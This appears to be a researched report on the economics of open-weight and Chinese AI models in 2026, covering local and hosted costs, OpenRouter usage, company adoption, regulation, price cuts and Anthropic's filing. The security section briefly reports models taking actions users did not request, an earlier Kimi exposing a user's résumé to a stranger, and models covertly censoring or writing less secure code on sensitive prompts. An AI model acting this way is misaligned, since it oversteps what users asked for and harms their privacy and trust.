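If a model runs on a laptop or desktop that its owner bought for other reasons, the fixed cost is zero and each additional answer costs only electricity. A Mac Studio running a dense 20 GB model draws about 170 watts and generates at most 27 tokens a second. At that speed, each token takes about 6 joules, so a million tokens use 1.75 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 30 cents at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

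This is more than the 18 cents Doubleword charges for a million output tokens from V4 Flash, and that price also covers the chips. At least with a dense model, local electricity alone costs more than the cheapest hosted tokens. A local mixture-of-experts model would use much less electricity. Either cost is trivial for one person. Someone who reads 100 answers of 1,000 tokens a day would spend about 90 cents a month on electricity.

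A local user saves more by giving up a subscription. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* lists the company's chat plans at $19 to $199 a month when paid monthly. If a small model on a laptop the user already owns does everything they wanted from the $19 plan, they save over $200 a year.

Buying a computer just to run a model is much harder to justify on cost. A $2,500 computer that lasts three years costs $69 a month. If an API charges 50 cents per million tokens and electricity costs 30 cents, the owner saves 20 cents per million and would have to generate about 350 million tokens a month to break even. That is about 130 tokens a second around the clock, five times the Mac's maximum with the 20 GB model.

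Running a large model at home doesn't save money either, unless the machines are almost always busy. In *Kimi K2.5*, Willison (2026) expected Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, a 595 GB download, to run on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, at $10,000 apiece. Spread over three years, the pair costs about $560 a month. Doubleword charges $3.41 per million output tokens for the next version, K2.6, so the owner would need to generate 63 tokens a second, day and night, to break even. Counting nine input tokens for each output token lowers this to 23 output tokens a second, still around the clock.

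The buyer of such a machine mainly needs memory, so the cost of local AI rises and falls with memory prices. How long the machine stays useful matters as much. If newer models need more memory than it has after two years, its monthly cost is 50% higher than if it had lasted three. A cloud customer can switch models by editing a line of code, but the owner of a machine with too little memory usually has to replace it, because Apple and many laptop makers solder the memory in place.

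## Who has switched to Chinese models, and what holds others back

Developers who buy tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter moved heavily towards open-weight models in the first half of 2026, and several well-known US companies have built Chinese models into their products. Nearly all of this use is on servers. Many customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed, and lower prices alone wouldn't address their reasons for staying.

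### Usage on OpenRouter

In 2025 OpenRouter customers still mostly used closed models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tracked daily use from May to September and found that closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and about 96% of revenue. Weighted by use, open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones. They averaged 89.6% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

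Other accounts of the same research give a different price ratio. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, an article from MIT's business school, puts the average prices at $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, a ratio of eight, but also says closed models cost six times as much. The revenue figures support six. Open models had 20.67% of the tokens and 4.18% of the revenue, so the price of a closed token divided by the price of an open one was

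(95.82 ÷ 79.33) ÷ (4.18 ÷ 20.67) ≈ 6.0

An open model that reaches 90% of a closed model's score can also make many more mistakes. If the closed model answers 85% of questions correctly and the open one 76%, the open model gets 60% more questions wrong.

Nagle and Yue found that customers often paid for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and higher-scoring. They estimated that moving this work to the better open models would save $24.8 billion a year across the market. The estimate leaves out the cost of switching and relies on public benchmarks. Open-weight models trail closed models by longer on private tests than on public ones, so some of these customers may have noticed a difference in their own work that didn't show up in the benchmarks.

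The picture changed quickly in 2026. Taboga estimated weekly use on OpenRouter, counting the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI together:

| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models of the four US labs | Their share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% | 0.19 trillion |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% | 2.88 trillion |
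| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% | 44.81 trillion |

The last column includes American open-weight models and closed models from other companies, so it isn't a count of Chinese models. But open-weight models clearly account for most of the growth. In mid-2026 they produced 69.1% of the tokens that could be labelled open or closed, according to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*.

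The four US labs' falling share is weaker evidence of switching than it looks. Their own volume nearly tripled between January and July, while everything else grew almost sixteenfold, so most of the change came from new work that went to other models. The totals don't show how much existing work left the US labs, which may have kept their customers or lost some and replaced them. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 both gained a lot of use without immediately taking it from other models.

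Shares on OpenRouter can also reverse. Demirer and colleagues put the open share at 45% in August 2025 and 25% in December, after Grok Code Fast 1 became popular, but they also write in the same paper that it stayed below 30% throughout. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about a third in late 2025. All these estimates describe one website, so a ten-point difference between two of them may mean nothing, but the fall from 62% to 23% is too large to explain that way.

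Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese models' share of weekly tokens was as low as 1.2% in late 2024, averaged 13% over the following year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. Open-weight models from the rest of the world averaged 13.7%.

### Whom OpenRouter leaves out

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a subscription. These customers mostly use closed models. The data also exclude companies that run open-weight models on their own servers and people who run them on a laptop.

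Nagle and Yue think that, on balance, OpenRouter's data overstate the use of open models. Developers who join a marketplace with hundreds of models are more likely than most to try an alternative, and the marketplace makes it easy. If they are right, the US labs' closed models have a much larger share of the whole market than the 23% they had on OpenRouter in July.

Token counts also weight cheap and expensive tasks equally. If closed models still cost six times as much as the rest in July 2026, the four labs' 23% of tokens accounted for about 64% of spending on OpenRouter. People also use the models for different work. Aubakirova and colleagues found that in 2025 more than half of open-weight use was roleplay and storytelling, while programming and technology made up over 80% of Claude use. Alibaba's Qwen was an exception among the Chinese models, with 40% to 60% of its tokens used for programming.

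### How buyers respond to price

Aubakirova and colleagues work at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in it. They drew on a set of more than 100 trillion tokens, plotted the price of each model against its use, and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Economists call this relationship price elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. Here it is about −0.06. If that number described how buyers behave, a model at a sixth of the price would attract only slightly more use:

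(1/6)^(−0.06) ≈ 1.11

That is 11% more. API providers would have little to fear from cheap rivals.

But the plot compares different models, and better models usually cost more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about 9,000 times the use of Qwen 2 7B, despite costing 38 times as much per token, because it was far more capable. Across hundreds of models, the opposing effects of quality and price on use nearly cancel out, so the line through the points is almost flat. A fair test of how price affects use would compare different prices for the same quality.

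Open-weight models provide one, because several hosts sell the same model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used about 32,500 daily observations of hosts and models, and held more and more constant:

| What the comparison holds constant | Price elasticity | Extra use when the price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 | 6% |
| The date and the model | −1.08 | 12% |
| The model on that date, and each host's usual level of use for it | −1.11 | 12% |

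The estimated response to price doubles when the comparison covers only copies of the same model. That estimate is still the wrong one for the argument about Chinese models, because it describes customers who have already chosen an open-weight model and are picking a host. If they don't pick one, OpenRouter's software does it for them, partly based on price. The estimate also covers responses over days, while a company may take months to decide to change models.

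Neither study measures how many Claude customers would leave if the price gap widened. That is hard to observe because closed labs seldom change the price of a model they already sell. Demirer and colleagues found price changes in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open models, weighted by use.

The same paper does show that willingness to pay depends on the work. In late 2025 customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (helping web pages rank higher) and 17 cents for translation. Translation customers also used much weaker models than programmers did. A cheap Chinese model that is good enough for translation can win that work without coming close to winning programming work.

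### Companies that use Chinese models

The best-documented adopters are three American companies that two US House committees investigated in 2026. The committees also examined whether US companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They published their findings on 20 November.

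| Company | Chinese models | What they do | How they run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Qwen | Answer guests and hosts, about 80,000 exchanges a day; summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | On a service provider's servers in the US |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | Many tasks, including lower-level AI work | At DoorDash's expense, with no payment to a Chinese developer |
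| Anysphere, maker of Cursor | Composer 2, which it developed from a Moonshot model | Write and edit code for Cursor's customers | As a service that Anysphere sells |

Airbnb said it was relying on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", according to an April letter to the company from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Airbnb's arrangement is closest to self-hosting on rented machines, because it pays for servers and has its own version of the weights, adapted to its own work. If the service provider runs the model for Airbnb and charges for answers, the arrangement would count as a hosted open model, but Alibaba earns nothing in either case.

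DoorDash's count of 25 Chinese model families includes any approved family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). All 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000. The count shows that DoorDash's engineers try many Chinese models and put them to work, but it gives little indication of how much of the company's AI budget goes to them. The mention of serving costs suggests that DoorDash runs at least some of the models itself.

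Anysphere's Cursor combines software and service. ComplexDiscovery reports that Anysphere released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 and, according to the committees' chairmen, built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anysphere holds the weights and trained them further, which only an open-weight model allows. Cursor's customers send requests to Anysphere and pay for the service, as they would with Claude. Many didn't know they were using a Chinese model, because that became public only when an independent developer identified it.

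These companies' choices are evidence that US businesses will use Chinese models, but not that the work is moving to local machines, because none of the companies runs a Chinese model on its customers' phones or laptops.

Airbnb's use would not appear in OpenRouter's rankings, and free downloads don't appear in the developer's sales. The committees therefore also looked at downloads. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model website over the previous year. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops*, written for a US government commission on China, that Hugging Face had more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026. Both counts include experiments that nobody put to use. A company may download a model once and answer millions of requests with it, while an automated test that fetches the same file every night adds 365 downloads a year.

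Some smaller companies have gone further. Lindy, a start-up that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to Taboga. The head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase has also praised Chinese models for cutting costs, according to a July 2026 Slashdot story.

These four companies all have their own engineers and sell their own products, in which the model is one part. Airbnb's guests want an answer about their booking and don't care which model wrote it. A law firm that buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff is in a different position, because it uses OpenAI's product every day.

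### Routing

A company can use both Chinese and American models, routing easy tasks to the cheaper one. DoorDash gave lower-level work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to Quartz (2026). Its AI research lab said that both K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 had beaten the Anthropic models it used before, at a lower cost. DoorDash's experience with K2.6 helped Moonshot's reputation, but DoorDash kept buying from Anthropic.

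A simple form of routing tries the cheap model first and passes the task on if it fails. If the cheap model costs c per task, the expensive one costs C, and the cheap one fails a fraction f of the time, the average cost is

c + f × C

If a cheap model costs a sixth as much as an expensive one and fails 30% of the time, trying it first and rerunning the failures on the expensive model costs 47% as much, on average, as using the expensive model alone. Trying the cheap model first saves money as long as it fails less than about 83% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the company notices every failure at no cost. That is nearly true in programming, where tests catch many mistakes, but an error in a contract may go unnoticed until it costs far more than the company saved on tokens.

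In a test by Cursor, its own Composer model and Claude Opus 4.8 built a web browser for $1,339, about 87% less than the little over $10,000 it cost with GPT-5.5 alone. This was a single project, and some of the saving may have come from switching frontier models rather than from routing, because the cheaper run used Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.5 for the hard parts.

Routing has been less common than this example suggests. Demirer and colleagues also studied companies that buy AI through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025. But most of those companies still put over 90% of their use on a single model, which looks more like experimenting than dividing work between models. Nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so the data offer little evidence about routing between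 different companies' models. They also predate the 2026 models.

Long agent jobs are also harder to divide between models, because the discount on stored text applies only to the model that processed it. If a company switches models halfway through, the new model must read the whole conversation at full price. Routing therefore works best when a job splits into separate pieces, for example with one model planning the work and another writing each file.

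Companies can also buy cheap models from US labs, which, as Taboga points out, sell families of models at different prices, such as Anthropic's Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Except on very long prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 has lower list prices for new input and output than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. A company can send its easy work to Haiku and its hard work to Fable without signing a new contract, so Anthropic keeps all of that business.

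### What a service includes beyond the model

Taboga argues that customers stay because they are buying a working service, and the weights are only one part of it. Users often notice the harness, the software around the model, more than any other part. In coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the harness selects which files the model sees, runs the code it writes, shows it the errors and asks the user before doing anything risky. A customer who replaces the model but keeps a harness designed for another one may get worse results from both.

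The model also needs current information and tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's databases. Weights don't change after training, so they don't include yesterday's share prices or a law amended last week. Someone has to find the right text and put it in the prompt. For questions about the wider world, that takes a web search index like Google's, which a company doesn't get by downloading Qwen.

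Limited serving capacity can also keep customers from switching. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after the K3 launch, so a customer ready to leave OpenAI could not have subscribed to Kimi during the pause. Developers could soon buy K3 from other hosts, but people who wanted the Kimi app had to wait.

Guarantees matter most to banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies. They need a supplier that promises a certain level of reliability, keeps records for auditors, stores data in a particular country and accepts legal liability if something goes wrong. Downloading a model provides none of this. A host can promise reliability and data protection for an open-weight model, and other companies may learn to sell the rest, which would make this less of an obstacle. Nagle compares these companies to Red Hat, which built a business on support for the free Linux operating system.

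Interconnects argues that closed labs currently earn their money from the most valuable office and technical work, where their agents already fit well, and that open models will take far longer to spread through the rest of the economy. That would explain why open models are growing so fast on OpenRouter, where customers mostly build their own products, while the closed labs keep growing too.

### The cost of switching

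Switching takes work even for customers who want to leave. People lose their chat history and whatever the assistant has learned about them. Companies have to reconnect their tools, renew access permissions and rewrite prompts they tuned for the old model. They also have to repeat their tests, since the new model will fail in different cases.

DoorDash told the committees that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model that sits inside a larger system, but could move most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The same obstacles apply to leaving an American model. How hard it is to switch depends mainly on how deeply a company has built the model into its systems.

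Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how quickly the savings repay that cost:

months to repay = cost of switching ÷ monthly saving

If replacing a deeply embedded model takes two engineers six months, and each costs $15,000 a month, the switch costs $180,000. A company that spends $100,000 a month on tokens and saves 60% by switching recovers that cost in three months. A company that spends $5,000 a month needs five years, and neither model will still be in use by then. Large buyers of tokens therefore have the most reason to switch, as Lindy did. The current supplier can also cut its prices after the company has paid for the move, which removes part of the saving.

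Customers who find a model that does what they need tend to keep it. Aubakirova and colleagues followed OpenRouter users who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, and about 40% were still active five months later. Later groups of new users left much faster. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, perhaps because they tried alternatives and preferred DeepSeek. Switching models is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so customers elsewhere probably stay longer.

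Some companies hold back because they misunderstand open models. A company that runs one on its own servers doesn't send its data to anyone, but Nagle says companies often believe that an open model will make their private data public.

### Security and censorship

Objections to Chinese models make more sense when the developer's service is considered separately from the weights. Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law of 2017, require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. This is a serious concern for anyone who sends confidential text to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own API, but a much smaller one for Airbnb. The House committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk that user data goes directly to China.

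Censorship is different because developers can train it into the weights, so it remains wherever the model runs. In its letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee repeated an earlier finding that such models "covertly censor and manipulate information". This will rarely matter for an assistant that handles refunds and lost keys, but it would be a problem for a newspaper or school that used the same model to answer questions about Taiwan. A company can change a model's answers with further training, but it has to know what to look for.

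Flaws in code may be harder to notice. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. That is a reason for a software company to test the model it plans to use, but it isn't evidence that Chinese models generally insert weaknesses.

Ordinary reliability also affects trust. Moonshot has acknowledged that when instructions are unclear, K3 can make decisions the user didn't ask for. Taboga mentions a 2026 case in which an earlier version of Kimi showed one user's résumé to a stranger. American models have also taken actions users didn't request, so K3 differs from them at most in degree on this point.

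A buyer may also not know that a product contains a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee says someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. Cursor's customers were not told that their coding software contained a Chinese model, so a company with a policy against such models could have broken it by renewing Cursor.

### Legal limits

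Private companies in the United States may use Chinese open-weight models. The restrictions that exist are narrower than the public debate suggests, and most of those under discussion are proposals:

| Measure | Whom it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's ban on DeepSeek products, February 2025 | Federal government systems | Adopted |
| Czech restriction on DeepSeek, July 2025 | State administration | Adopted |
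| Z.ai's place on the US Entity List | Companies that export US technology to Z.ai | Adopted |
| No Adversarial AI Act, June 2025 | US federal agencies that buy or use AI from foreign adversaries | Not passed as of August 2026 |
| House committees' proposed ban on Chinese models, November 2026 | Federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure | Recommendation |
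| House committees' proposed "AI bill of materials", November 2026 | Products that contain AI models | Recommendation |

The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to Z.ai, but it does not forbid them to download a model that Z.ai has published. Some states and many employers may have their own rules, and a company that sells to the US government has to consider what its contracts allow.

Parts of the US industry oppose the proposals. In July 2026 NVIDIA and a large group of technology companies, including most US AI labs, signed an open letter defending open weights. Taboga summarises the case against blanket bans, which is that they would deny Western companies cheap models and reduce the pressure on US suppliers to compete. He thinks rules should treat a service run in China differently from weights run on a domestic server.

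Political attention can discourage companies even without a law. The House committees' letter included Airbnb's remark that Qwen was fast and cheap. DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang wrote in July that a Moonshot model offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost" (Fortune, 2026), and the committees cited one of his posts when they wrote to DoorDash that month. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the first letters asked for records of how the companies had chosen their models and any communication with the Chinese developers. Other executives have good reason to keep quiet about using Chinese models, so public examples probably understate how many companies have adopted them.

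The committees fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. After small American carriers installed Huawei and ZTE equipment, Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models could also take years. DoorDash's answers suggest that many uses would be much easier to remove than telecoms equipment. The hard cases would be models that a company has customised and built into a larger system, and products like Composer 2, whose buyers would first have to find out which model was inside.

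## What open-weight competition has done to prices, revenue and share prices

An open-weight model can cost OpenAI or Anthropic money without taking any of their customers, because people who have a cheap alternative will pay only so much for a better model. Between June and September 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest line of models by about 90%, while the best closed models now cost about a fifth less than in the summer. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter. When Kimi K3 came out, another Chinese lab's shares fell furthest.

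### How a cheap rival limits a price

Suppose a frontier model completes a certain kind of task 90% of the time. An open-weight model completes it 80% of the time and costs $0.05 per attempt. If a completed task is worth V dollars to the buyer, the frontier model is the better purchase as long as its price P satisfies

P ≤ 0.05 + (0.9 − 0.8) × V

For a task worth $1, such as sorting a customer's email, the buyer will pay at most $0.15. For a task worth $100, such as fixing a fault in a program, the limit is $10.05. A provider that charges slightly less than the limit keeps every customer, so its market share can stay the same while its revenue falls.

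Without an open-weight model, the buyer would pay up to $0.90 to have the email sorted and $90 to have the program fixed. Competition from that model cuts both sums by more than 80%, but the provider's profit depends on what remains. If each attempt costs the provider $0.20 in chip time, it can't profitably sell the frontier model for sorting email, but it still earns $9.85 on each attempt to fix the program.

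The limit falls as the open-weight model catches up. If its success rate reaches 85%, the buyer would pay at most $0.10 for the email and $5.05 for the program. More expensive mistakes raise the limit. If a failed attempt at the program causes $50 of extra repair work, the original limit of $10.05 rises to $15.05.

Retries also lower the limit. If the buyer can check the result for free and tries once more after a failure, the open-weight model succeeds 96% of the time, at an average cost of $0.06, and the frontier model succeeds 99% of the time. The most the buyer would pay for each frontier attempt at the program then drops to about $2.78. This assumes a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but models often fail the same hard task repeatedly.

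An hour of coding help costs around $10 with one of the top US models and under 50 cents with DeepSeek, according to a developer whom Taboga cites. An engineer who costs $15,000 a month costs about $94 an hour, so the US model pays for itself if it saves about six minutes more per hour than DeepSeek does.

### The price cuts of 2026

On 30 July 2026, two weeks after Moonshot launched K3, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80%. The price of output tokens fell from $6 to $1.20 per million. It also cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Anthropic had launched Claude Sonnet 5 a month earlier at a temporary price of $10 per million output tokens, and in August it cancelled the planned increase.

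Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributes these decisions to Chinese competition and notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40, compared with $10 for Sonnet 5. The evidence is most direct for Luna. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reproduces OpenAI's chart of model quality against cost per task and points out that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without its price cut.

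Luna was also five weeks old, and OpenAI had not replaced it with a cheaper design. Serving costs rarely fall by 80% in five weeks, so either the original price included a large profit or OpenAI accepted a much smaller one, perhaps even a loss, to win customers.

Subscribers also got discounts, in the form of "usage resets". Chat and coding subscriptions limit how much a customer can use in a given period, and a reset restores the full allowance before the period ends. In August, Cloutier and colleagues described providers giving customers these resets, which are in effect free credit that doesn't appear on any price list.

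The cuts continued in the autumn. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and about an hour and a half later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost 40% less to run than Opus 5, through a mixture of lower token prices and cheaper rereading of stored text. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of the previous Terra.

| Model line | Input / output price, June or July 2026 | Input / output price, November 2026 | Fall in output price |
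|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 92% |
| OpenAI's Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | 67% |
| Anthropic's Opus | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | 20% |
| Anthropic's Fable | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | 20% |

Sol's price fell partly because Sol is no longer OpenAI's best model. GPT-5.6 Sol held that place in July, but GPT-6 Sol ranks below GPT-6 Astra, which cost $50 per million output tokens in October and now costs $40. A customer who always wants OpenAI's best model therefore pays a third more per output token than in July. One would expect this pattern if cheap rivals limit prices, because open-weight models do much of Luna's work well but are further behind on the hardest tasks.

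Open-weight models weren't the only cause of the price cuts. OpenAI told VentureBeat that better caching and more efficient serving had let it lower prices (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other, and *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) asked whether they were in a race to the bottom. *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives more weight to Chinese open models, which had been taking market share and pushing US labs towards better value for months. All three explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from published prices how much each contributed.

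DeepSeek narrowed the gap from the other side when it raised its prices in August, which made V4-Pro dearer per output token than Luna.

### Price cuts as a way to keep customers

A provider may also charge less now to keep a customer from leaving later. Xu and colleagues studied this decision in a mathematical model with two periods and three companies. An incumbent developer licenses an AI model to a deployer, such as Cursor, which builds an application on it. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival AI model. At the start, the incumbent sets its licence fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools and rights it gives away.

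The deployer then decides how much to spend on adapting the model to its users. As people use the application, the deployer learns how the model behaves, which makes the same model cheaper to adapt in the second period. Openness also makes adaptation cheaper, but some of what the incumbent publishes will help the deployer adopt the entrant's model later. The incumbent's best choice depends on how much the deployer learns:

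| Strategy | When it pays | Licence fee | Openness | In the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Learning is weak | High | Full | The deployer switches to the entrant |
| Defend | Learning is moderate | High | Restricted | The deployer stays |
| Dominate | Learning is strong | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend | The deployer stays |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's price cuts look most like Dominate. A company that tunes its prompts, tests and tools to GPT-6 Luna while it costs 50 cents has a reason to keep using OpenAI's models later. But Xu and colleagues found that the incumbent struggles to keep the deployer if the deployer's experience carries over to other models. DoorDash told Congress that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately, so its experience seems to carry over quite well.

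Xu and colleagues found that a government requirement of full openness can leave society worse off. An incumbent that would otherwise choose the Dominate strategy can no longer keep the deployer, so it raises its fee to earn what it can before the deployer leaves. The higher fee reduces adaptation in the first period, and this loss can outweigh the benefit of extra openness in the second. They call this an openness trap, which can disappear when the deployer's experience is transferable.

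A developer that owns the application itself, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, can avoid charging a separate deployer. In the economic model, this raises profits and consumer welfare when learning is strong. When learning is weak, it can lower both, because the application is tied to one AI model even if a rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

Xu and colleagues' theoretical model holds the quality of the developer's AI model fixed, so the incumbent can compete only through price and openness. In practice, US labs usually respond to a rival by releasing a better model. Anthropic answered K3 on 24 July with Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index.

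### Revenue and margins

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, appeared on 26 October. An amendment a week later added figures for the third quarter, the quarter that included the July and August price cuts.

Most of the figures below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The shares of revenue spent on computing come from *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (Huxiu, 2026) for the second quarter and *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) for the third.

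| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure, as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity, which was $2 billion in the third quarter.

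Price reductions on new model versions and discounts in customers' contracts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the two quarters, according to the company. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use must have added about $6 billion. If Anthropic had sold the same amount at the old prices, its revenue would have been about 3.5% higher and its adjusted margin about 18%. It would probably have sold less at those prices, so the cuts cost it less than these figures suggest.

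Anthropic blames its operating loss mainly on the cost of computing power. It spent $5 billion renting capacity at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under its long contracts. If it were losing its customers to open-weight models, it would have idle chips instead of needing to rent more.

Its existing customers have mostly stayed and spent more. Net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after counting those who had left. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the previous twelve months, and about 250 had each brought in over $10 million.

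Growth slowed sharply, but probably for reasons that have little to do with Chinese models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic struggled mainly against OpenAI, because users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable had problems over data retention, and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that companies use less AI in the summer.

According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic discusses Chinese rivals in its filing partly as a matter of regulation, warning that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster. If regulators delayed Anthropic's next model by three months, open-weight labs would have three more months to catch up with the current one, lowering the most Anthropic could charge for it.

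OpenAI hasn't filed such a document, so its finances are known mostly from leaks and its own statements. Yicai reported in October that the company expected annualised revenue of $70 billion by the end of 2026. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates in its profile *Anthropic* that Anthropic had reached $80 billion by the end of October. OpenAI's spending may be the bigger worry. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半*, cites market reports that OpenAI expects to use up $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

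### Recovering the cost of training

A lab must pay for a model before it earns anything from it, and a short capability lag leaves little time to earn the money back at a high price. The gross profit it needs each month is

development cost ÷ months before rivals catch up

If a model costs $1 billion to develop and leads for four months, the lab must earn a gross profit of $250 million a month to recover that cost during the lead. Gross profit here means what customers pay minus the cost of answering their requests. If answering requests takes half of revenue, the lab needs sales of $500 million a month from that model alone. With an eight-month lead, it would need half as much.

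Anthropic can meet such a target. In the third quarter it had about $7.1 billion left after paying for all its computing and infrastructure, or $2.4 billion a month, which would recover $1 billion in about two weeks. The computing and infrastructure payments almost certainly include training, since in 2023 they were more than ten times revenue. Anthropic also has to pay its staff and develop the next model.

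Smaller labs are in a much weaker position. Early in 2026, Z.ai's cloud service was bringing in about 1.7 billion yuan (roughly $235 million) a year, which is less than the example requires in a month. Z.ai can survive only by spending far less on each model or by raising money from investors, and it does both.

The four-month limit is too strict in some ways. Customers don't all leave as soon as an open-weight model catches up, and open-weight models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. Much of the spending also helps with the next model, because a lab keeps its data, tools and training methods.

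But a model's time at the top is often shorter than the lag. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since agents took off, compared with every 213 days in the first years of language models. Each release makes older models less valuable, including the lab's own, so it is more useful to ask whether total gross profit from being ahead covers total spending on staying ahead. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if that fails.

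### How share prices reacted to R1 and K3

Investors reacted quite differently to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Taboga compared share prices from the close on 24 January to the close on 27 January 2025 for R1, and from 15 to 17 July 2026 for K3. R1 came out on 20 January, but the market moved only after people saw how many users it was attracting.

| | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
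| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly US technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |

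The last two rows show contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges that let people bet on the companies' value before the companies go public. Few people trade these contracts, so their prices are only a rough guide to that value.

R1's low price alarmed investors in 2025. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, and DeepSeek's reported training costs were very low. If good models needed so little computing, companies would presumably buy fewer chips. K3 came with no claim of low training costs and sold for $15, close to what US labs charged. Taboga interprets the 2026 share price falls as a response to another credible supplier charging about the same as existing ones.

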